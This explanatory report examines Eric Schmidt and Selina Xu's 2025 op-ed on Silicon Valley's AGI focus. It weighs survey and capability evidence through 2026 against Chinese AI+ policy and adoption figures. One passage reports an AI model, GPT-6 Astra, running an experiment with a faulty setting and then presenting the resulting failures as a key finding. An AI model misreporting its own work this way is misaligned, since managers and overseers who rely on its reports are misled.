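# Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu's 2025 op-ed against Silicon Valley's focus on superhuman AI

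## What Schmidt and Xu argued in August 2025

On 19 August 2025, the *New York Times* published an opinion essay by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A ..." It also circulated as "Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America." Schmidt and Xu argued that American technology companies were fixated on building AI that surpasses humans. They warned that the United States could fall behind China in using existing AI while the companies pursued that goal.

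Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. By the summer of 2025 he was running Relativity Space, which makes 3D-printed rockets (Tang, *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules*, 2025). Xu leads research on China and AI policy in Schmidt's private office and previously reported for Bloomberg News (NüVoices, *AI Competition, Technofutures, and Writing, a Conversation with Selina Xu*, 2026).

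They had written for the same newspaper three months earlier. *The Middle Kingdom Rising* (2025), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the opening of that piece, "DeepSeek. Temu. TikTok. China Tech Is Starting to Pull Ahead." In it Schmidt recalled that when he met China's top leaders with Henry Kissinger in July 2023, they did not seem to grasp how powerful AI was. Xu returned to China 19 months later and found people talking over dinner about DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot. After that May piece on China's rise, they turned in August to what they thought American companies were doing wrong.

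### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ mostly in how capable the AI must be. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, set a higher standard in a commentary on the op-ed, defining AGI as AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains. The choice of definition can determine whether AGI counts as already achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had declared AGI achieved, while researchers were publishing papers that concluded the opposite.

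Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that some people in Silicon Valley have long believed it will arrive soon.

Schmidt and Xu did not distinguish AGI from superhuman AI. The headline refers to superhuman AI, but the text begins with doubts about when AGI will arrive and soon describes the goal as AI powerful enough to surpass humans. In a later podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Xu explained AGI as AI with human-level intelligence, a lower bar than the one in the op-ed. A machine could therefore meet Xu's spoken definition and still fall well short of what the headline describes, which matters for anyone checking the argument against later events.

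Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, public services and households, as distinct from its invention. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who appeared on the podcast with Xu, gave an example from his years living in China. By 2014, a man selling baked potatoes out of an oil drum had put up a QR code so customers could pay by phone.

### The argument step by step

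*NYTimes on AI* (2025), another New Savanna post, reproduces long passages of the August essay. The reasoning in them has five steps.

1. Nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive. Schmidt and Xu wrote that science had yet to find a clear path to intelligence beyond the human level. They cited a survey in which most AI researchers doubted that current approaches would get there, and a worry that the rapid growth in capabilities might falter. Some experts, they added, think the goal requires new computing architectures, beyond those underlying large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT).

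2. The companies spend as though it were near. A single data center can cost more than $100 billion. Meta and others had offered AI researchers signing bonuses above $100 million. Elon Musk's company xAI was reportedly getting through $1 billion a month, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, expected the cost of training a leading model to reach $10 billion or even $100 billion within two years.

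3. This fixation has a price at home. It alienates the general public, and it leads companies to pass over crucial opportunities to use the technology they already have.

4. China concentrates on use. While some people in Silicon Valley issue doomsday warnings, Chinese companies are putting AI into WeChat (the app through which much of the country chats and pays), and into hospitals, electric cars and home appliances. Farmers in rural villages have taken part in competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. Alibaba's Quark became the country's most downloaded AI assistant, partly because it can help with medical diagnosis. Since 2024 the government has backed all this with a national policy, the AI+ initiative.

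5. The United States therefore risks falling behind. China does not need the better model for this to happen. If American companies kept the strongest systems and few people outside the industry made much use of them, a country with somewhat weaker systems in its factories and clinics could still gain more from AI.

The third step seems the hardest to establish. The sums in the second show how much the companies were spending on the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, but they don't prove that the companies were neglecting practical uses. A data center that trains a model can also run it for customers. Sheehan's remarks on the podcast suggest that the trade-off may be sharper in China, where US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. He reasoned that a government with few chips would not tell local officials across the country to deploy AI in health care and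 manufacturing if it wanted to save those chips for one giant AGI project. American companies can get far more computing power, so if the pursuit of AGI is crowding out practical work in the United States, the likelier shortages are of talent and managers' attention, which are harder to measure.

The fourth step is a comparison. Schmidt and Xu wrote that China was "far less concerned" with surpassing humans than the United States was. The existence of a Chinese laboratory that wants AGI would not refute this claim, but evidence that the Chinese state was pursuing both goals with comparable energy would undermine it.

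### What the authors saw in Shanghai

Schmidt and Xu attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in late July, about three weeks before their essay appeared. Schmidt spoke at the opening ceremony with Harry Shum, a former executive vice-president of Microsoft. According to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025), Schmidt called for the United States and China to work together to keep the world stable and AI tools under human control. He wanted the two countries to agree on whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own. Tang reported Schmidt's view that no method yet exists to make AI follow the rules.

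Schmidt and Xu described grandparents and young children at the conference wandering among the exhibits, gasping at the displays and playing with humanoid robots. They took this as a sign of a wider optimism about AI in China, which they attributed to the everyday uses listed in the fourth step. On this account, people come to like AI if they encounter it as something helpful, but not if they mostly hear about it as a distant and possibly dangerous goal.

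Xu gave a fuller description to the Center for Humane Technology. She said that about 30,000 people came and the tickets sold out. Visitors shook hands with robots and watched them fight. She also said some of it was hype, since people were steering some robots by remote control and others fell over or reacted in the wrong way. She was struck that the crowd was enthusiastic anyway.

This scene is weak evidence about Chinese opinion, because families who buy tickets to an AI exhibition for a weekend outing are presumably keener on AI than their neighbors. It also can't show whether using AI tools makes people more enthusiastic about AI, since a public that already welcomed new technology would take up those tools faster.

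### What they recommended and what they conceded

The essay's advice is more modest than its headline. Schmidt and Xu argued that carefully refining and using existing models could already deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI, in fields such as science, education and health care. Using these models would start what they called a flywheel, in which useful applications make the public more enthusiastic about AI, which presumably leads people to adopt more applications. They also wanted the uses of AI to advance along with the frontier.

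That last point makes it hard to read the essay as a call to stop building better models, since keeping uses in pace with the frontier assumes that somebody keeps moving it. Schmidt and Xu also qualified their criticism, objecting to a country "solely fixated" on AGI and to people "only" asking whether it had arrived. The headline's "stop obsessing" is advice about how much attention and effort AGI receives, and a reader could accept it without wanting any laboratory to close. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so this sharper wording may not have been Schmidt and Xu's own.

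Schmidt and Xu granted that AI was already better than the average person at many cognitive tasks, such as solving some of the hardest solvable problems in mathematics and programming at the level of a junior developer. They called the progress since ChatGPT's debut in 2022 extraordinary and accepted that models had kept improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. But they questioned whether, and how soon, this approach would produce AI that surpasses human intelligence.

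Schmidt and Xu's recommendation to use existing tools more widely would make sense on almost any forecast, but their complaint about Silicon Valley's obsession with AGI holds only if they are right to doubt that AGI is close. If it were close, and the first country to build it could have it improve itself, a few years' head start in hospital software would count for little, and the spending that Schmidt and Xu deplored might look prudent.

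Many people in Washington had been thinking in roughly the same way. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) discussed the op-ed the day it appeared and described a consensus that he said Schmidt had done more than anyone to shape. It combined four beliefs: that competition with China matters above everything else, that AGI is coming soon, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that America's great advantage is its control over the chips needed to train powerful AI. Farrell surmised that the whole bet depended on the hope of a self-improving system.

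Compared with that list, the op-ed is a narrower break than it first appears. Schmidt and Xu were no longer confident that AGI is near, but they still described a race with China, now over diffusion. The reason they gave Americans for caring about it was that "our nation risks falling behind China." One could argue for wider use of AI without mentioning China, on the ground that better diagnosis is good for patients. Schmidt and Xu did point to such benefits, but they put the rivalry in the opening paragraph. This fits oddly with what Schmidt had said on stage in Shanghai, though someone can want to out-compete a country commercially and still want to agree on safety rules with it.

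### The moment of publication

The op-ed's timing helped its case. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many people had hoped for a leap like those from GPT-3 and GPT-4. *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This*, a post on the writer Cal Newport's website, judged it marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025), published on 18 August, the day before the op-ed, also reported the chief executive's prediction that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Some of the anger had less to do with the new model's intelligence than with its colder manner, and OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for users who disliked the change. The bad reception is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI was improving.

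Investors were nervous as well. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, called the op-ed widely discussed and listed it among the signs of a turn in mood that month. Altman had talked of a bubble, a sell-off had taken $1 trillion off the value of the S&P 500 share index, and an MIT survey had put the failure rate of companies' generative AI pilots at 95%. That failure rate may support Schmidt and Xu's suspicion that American firms had neglected the patient work of fitting AI to their business, but it may also mean that the existing tools were less ready for use than the pair supposed.

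Some people in the industry were making similar complaints. Fortune (2025) quoted Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist at the digital health company Lirio, who said that promoters of AGI draw resources away from applications that could benefit society sooner. It also noted that executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled," slang for believing in AGI.

On 3 September the *New York Times* ran a related essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, titled "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking" (cited in Simanaitis, 2025). Marcus took GPT-5 as proof that scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computing power and data, was producing smaller gains, and he called for a rethink of both research strategy and regulation. Schmidt and Xu shared some of his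 doubts about scaling, but they mainly objected to Silicon Valley's priorities. A reader who disagreed with Marcus about scaling could still agree with them that too few Americans were getting much use out of existing models.

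## Evidence on how near superhuman AI is: the expert survey and later results

### The AAAI survey

The op-ed's main evidence that science lacked a path to superhuman AI was a survey of 475 people, more than three-quarters of whom doubted current methods. The survey appears in AAAI (2025), a March 2025 report by a panel of 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society. In the part on AGI, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

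AAAI aimed the survey at its whole community, and 475 people chose to respond. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of academics, who rarely get to train the largest models. It's unclear which way this biases the results, because company researchers see more of the latest work but also have a financial interest in optimism.

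Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions were also optional and a similar share of respondents answered them, the 76% figure covers roughly 150 to 260 people, and Schmidt and Xu were wrong to apply it to all 475.

The wording is also loose. TechSpot took "scaling up current AI approaches" to mean adding more computing power and data to current models. A respondent could also have taken it to cover everything the field was then doing, including reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. OpenAI had released o1, a model that learned to reason this way, in September 2024, while the panel was still at work. Two respondents who expected the same future could have answered differently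 because one considered o1 a new approach and the other considered it an extension of current ones.

The larger difficulty is that the survey question included no date. A researcher who thought AGI needed one more invention, and expected that invention by 2027, would have answered "unlikely", and so would a colleague who expected AGI in 2100. People in the industry did hold views like the first researcher's. The investor Paul Graham remarked in 2025 that AI insiders believed AGI needed several new discoveries but expected them to come, judging by the past rate.

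Katja Grace and colleagues had surveyed AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A forecast that shifts by 69 years with the phrasing deserves little trust, but both versions are compatible with the AAAI result. Doubt about scaling therefore supports Schmidt and Xu's statement that the path was unclear, but not an inference that AGI was far away.

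Another result from the same survey would arguably have supported Schmidt and Xu's argument better. Van der Weij pointed out in a forum post that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. That result is about priorities, as most of the op-ed was, and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Two replies from 2025

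Bill Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, endorsed the op-ed the day it appeared. In *NYTimes on AI*, after the passage on the survey, he added his own complaint that an excessive commitment to machine learning was skewing research, education and training, and that the field needed work on other approaches. The AAAI responses gave his view some support. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

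Benzon ended with "Amen," but his remedy differs from Schmidt and Xu's. They wanted Americans to get more out of existing models, nearly all of which are products of machine learning, while he wanted researchers to explore other approaches. His remedy would not help a hospital or a factory in the next few years.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the opposing case in September 2025 in response to Gary Marcus's *New York Times* essay on the "fever dream" of superintelligence. His argument also bears on Schmidt and Xu's doubts about continued growth. He conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 and that the model was only a little better than its immediate predecessors. But he thought it should be compared with the original GPT-4, and it was much better than that model. Users had seen the gains in small steps because OpenAI had released several models in between.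 He also did not accept GPT-5 as a test of scaling, because OpenAI had designed it to use computing power efficiently and had not made it much bigger.

Mowshowitz argued that one disappointing release could not rule out AGI within years, and he noted that Marcus's own estimate, 8 to 15 years, was already very soon for something so consequential. He didn't claim that AGI was about to arrive, and he rejected Anthropic's expectation that developers could build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026.

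In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published the day after the op-ed, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps he had thought possible for that year. He used figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

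### Mathematics after August 2025

Schmidt and Xu acknowledged that AI could answer some of the world's hardest solvable math problems. Over the next 14 months, AI moved on to problems that nobody had solved.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs a math benchmark called FrontierMath. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems were too easy to show differences between the best models.

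On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It also supplied a version for the proof checker Lean. Many optimization problems, such as finding the best way to split a network in two, seem to have no fast exact solution, so programmers settle for approximations. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed the opinion of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction. Her opinion counts against a common reason for doubting language models, which was that they could only recombine what people had already written.

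In a smaller case, von Hippel (2026) challenged AI companies to complete a calculation in physics, his former field. He wanted one that was hard because of the labor involved, since nobody can say in advance how difficult a new idea is to find. Claude, Anthropic's model, completed it within a month, he reported in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website.

These results come from fields where a machine or a specialist can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning works best. In those fields, it's hard to argue that science had no path to outperforming human experts. The models also descended from the large language models that some of the experts in the op-ed said would need to be replaced with a new architecture.

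### Longer tasks and ordinary work

The time horizons METR measured also rose quickly. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalled that the record was about five hours when she made her forecasts in January, and that she had expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's original forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

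The individual estimates are uncertain. The one for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so models could go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. GPT-5's horizon was already longer than that, which suggests that the gains since August 2025 were harder to make than some of the earlier ones.

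Such gains may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Epoch tested six models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

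*We tried to automate Epoch* by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), an account of the previous round, gives an example of the kind of mistake that a score of 65% can hide. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. A manager would have to catch such a mistake, which takes some of the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace.

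But Epoch had also removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The finding that no model passed any task therefore partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept, since it may drop a task once a model passes it reliably. The result still shows that much of Epoch's work was beyond the models in November 2026, but not how much of it they had already taken over.

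METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar." In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from his reconstruction of the benchmark figures, but it is large enough to remain even if those figures are substantially wrong.

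A single model can beat specialists at mathematics and still fail at the work of a research assistant. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" for this reason (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Schmidt and Xu seem to have had in mind AI that surpasses humans in general, and by that standard nobody had publicly released AGI by late 2026.

### AI that speeds up AI research

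The strongest reason to think the remaining gap could close quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

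"Naive" is her own word, and the evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Research also depends on choosing which questions to pursue, and the models did badly at that kind of judgment in METR's and Epoch's tests.

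"No clear path" seems a fair description of expert opinion in August 2025. By November 2026, measurements supported a candidate path, and the dispute had shifted to whether progress along it would stall on work that nobody can grade automatically.

### Training costs and the scaling debate

The op-ed used Dario Amodei's forecast of training costs to show how much companies were staking on AGI. Anthropic's later disclosures suggest much smaller sums for most of its models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capability. Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

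An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at realistic efficiency, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, they would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. Amodei's lower figure, $10 billion, is about 50 to 70 times as much.

This weakens the idea that the industry could advance only by multiplying the cost of each training run. It doesn't refute the two-year forecast, which still had more than eight months to run. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest ones may have used more. The estimate also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

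Kaplan's data also help to explain why scaling looked exhausted to some people in 2025. Developers first train a model to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. Lower is better, and more computing power usually brings the loss down. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and doesn't affect it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) set the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

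| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text, but it scored below both o1 and o3. This partly supports the AAAI respondents who doubted that more pretraining would be enough. Respondents who took "current approaches" to include reinforcement learning had less reason for doubt, since o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

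Pretraining was also still improving. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was markedly more capable than Fable 5.2.

Spending on data centers can still be rational when training runs are cheaper. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers find better algorithms by trying many that fail. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said progress may speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

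## Evidence from China: policy documents, adoption figures and opinion polls

Schmidt and Xu claimed that China cares less about AGI than the United States does, that China is ahead in putting AI to use, and that the United States lags because it focuses on AGI. These claims don't depend much on when AGI arrives. On 26 August 2025, a week after the op-ed, the Chinese government published its most detailed plan yet for AI in the economy, which allowed an early check of their account of Chinese policy.

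### The AI+ directive

The AI+ initiative first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024 and returned in 2025, but officials did not explain what it covered until August 2025, according to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*. The name follows the "Internet+" policy of 2015, with a sector after the plus sign, as in "AI+manufacturing." The State Council, China's cabinet, picked six fields in its August directive: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

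In CSET's translation, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets two numerical targets, both for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own): over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Its 2035 target, which has no number, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

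Other accounts describe the targets differently. *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, by Council on Foreign Relations president Michael Froman, attributes them to China's 14th Five-Year Plan and gives them as AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027, 90% by 2030 and 100% by 2035. But that plan ran from 2021 to 2025, and the directive has no 100% target.

It's also unclear what the percentages measure. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* took 70% to mean a share of the Chinese population. In its translation, the smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables. For *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the rates applied to the six fields or to the whole economy. They disagreed, and most said the text was unclear.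 He considered the targets close to impossible to reach and impossible to measure. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also found no guidance on measurement. If a new phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get much of the way to 70% as people replace their old phones, without any factory changing how it works.

Sheehan thinks the numbers matter mainly as a signal. He describes such documents as "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces a priority and local officials who want promotion look for ways to act on it. After the national AI plan of 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund. A similar response to AI+ is beginning. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), issued that December, aims for more than 70% by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027. This exceeds the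 national target, though nobody has defined the measure.

### Whether Beijing wants AGI

The directive does not mention AGI, as Xu pointed out on the Center for Humane Technology podcast. She said that most Chinese companies were thinking about applications and trying to make a profit. She named DeepSeek as an exception, but said it was working on efficient models and not building ever bigger data centers. She warned that it is hard to know what China's top leaders think.

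The main objection came from CSET, in a commentary that also responded to a similar op-ed by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI center. CSET agreed with both op-eds that the American focus on large language models was distracting companies from practical applications and other lines of research, but said China had "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China pursues AGI and diffusion together, and it is trying several routes to AGI, including large language models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired AI, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI, which learns continuously from the physical world.

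The embodied route to AGI most weakens the contrast Schmidt and Xu draw between applying AI and pursuing AGI. According to CSET, several leading Chinese scientists consider it the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI, because a machine that acts in the world has limitless data, can learn by itself and can share what it learns with other machines. If they are right, a factory robot is both an application and an AGI experiment, and we can't infer from the number of robots which of the two the government had in mind. Unlike the op-ed, CSET wanted the United States to back several approaches to AI with national resources.

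Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, went further and called AGI a top priority of the Communist Party's technology planners. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI," and in April 2025 Shanghai started an AGI program whose subfields included embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. That month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson concluded that frontier research and diffusion are inseparable parts of one strategy.

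Johnson's local examples are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state fund work labelled AGI. His reading of the August directive is less convincing. He took its support for agents and foundation models to mean that "applied AGI" had become a national benchmark, but the State Council didn't use the term, and its numerical targets concern the spread of devices and agents. The newsletter aisafetychina noted in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* that the Chinese phrase can also mean "general artificial intelligence" and need not carry the associations of the English "AGI." One of Johnson's examples, a contest in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, was for applications.

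Still, the directive covers more than applications. In Geopolitechs' translation, it also calls for "multi-path technology exploration" in basic models and for very large computing clusters, both of which fit CSET's account.

National policy then moved a little toward AGI. The draft Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the government submitted to the legislature on 5 March 2026, included a line about exploring "development paths of artificial general intelligence," in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Aisafetychina called this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023, and judged the wording deliberately cautious. Trivium had thought something like this might happen, recalling that Chinese officials took up the word "metaverse" within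 a year of Mark Zuckerberg's promoting it and then used it mostly to support industrial applications of virtual reality.

People who read the new plan closely did not see a turn toward an AGI race. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that it prioritized broad deployment, and Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called its tone on AI "remarkably subdued." In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a congressional committee that April, Chan (2026) said flatly that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

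So "far less concerned" seems a fair description of the central government's priorities, though it doesn't mean unconcerned. The phrase doesn't fit some Chinese companies well. Johnson quoted Alibaba's chief executive, who in September 2025 called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

### Choice or constraint

Sheehan argues that a government saving chips for one giant AGI project would not tell officials everywhere to deploy AI. This is good evidence about what Beijing is doing, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would do the same if it had all the chips it wanted. American firms have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. Chinese firms are also short of money. Chan reported that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft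 planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, according to figures Sheehan used. Xu said on the podcast that much of the funding for training frontier models had dried up and that most of the money had gone into applications.

There are also signs that China's focus on adoption reflects a real preference. China was already pushing new technologies into every sector with Internet+ in 2015 and the national AI plan in 2017, before the main American restrictions on chip sales in 2022. Even with more chips, it would have a reason to want productivity gains soon, because its population is aging. Trivium put the share of Chinese people over 60 at about 22%, with a forecast of 32.5% by 2035, and read AI+ as an attempt to keep the economy growing with fewer workers.

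Chan thought both explanations were true, which seems right. They may also be hard to separate by now, since *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) described China's adaptations to the export controls as increasingly durable. Schmidt and Xu presented China as an example for Americans to learn from. But to the extent that China concentrates on applications because it lacks chips, its behavior shows how to cope with a shortage that American companies don't have to the same degree.

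### Who uses AI more

In a poll by Edelman, a public relations firm, 60% of Chinese employees reported using AI weekly, compared with 37% of American workers. The gap fits the op-ed, but respondents in the two countries may not mean the same thing by "using AI." Weekly users include both people who ask a chatbot to polish one email a week and people who have rebuilt their jobs around AI. Chinese employees whose managers are under orders to adopt AI may also feel some pressure to say they use it.

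The official count of users raises a similar problem. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the China Internet Network Information Center reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, a little over a third of the population and 266 million more than six months earlier. The newspaper argued that the number of users mattered less than what they were using AI for.

Froman reported that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. This is the strongest figure in China's favor, though it measures automation more than AI. Many industrial robots repeat a programmed movement and need no AI, and China has far more manufacturing to automate. The humanoid robots that impressed visitors in Shanghai are at an earlier stage. On the podcast, Sheehan described the robotics startups'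 products as "demonstration technology" that was not yet making money in factories.

Froman also cited an estimate by China's industry ministry that more than 60% of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025. "Some form" could include a single camera that checks for defects, and the ministry was assessing a campaign that it helps to run.

Some specialists think China is behind in diffusion. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, pointed to the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies and to regulatory obstacles. Trivium summarized his wider argument that a technology like AI has to reach countless small and medium-sized businesses, and that market forces do this better than central planning. It also cited a 2022 survey in which only 4.5% of executives at state-owned companies, which Beijing wants to lead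 the adoption of AI, said their digital transformation was meeting expectations. When these companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek in early 2025, the newsletter ChinAI found the results "shallow, narrow, and slow," as Sheehan recalled. Hope (2025), in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, also reported experts' warnings that current efforts were superficial.

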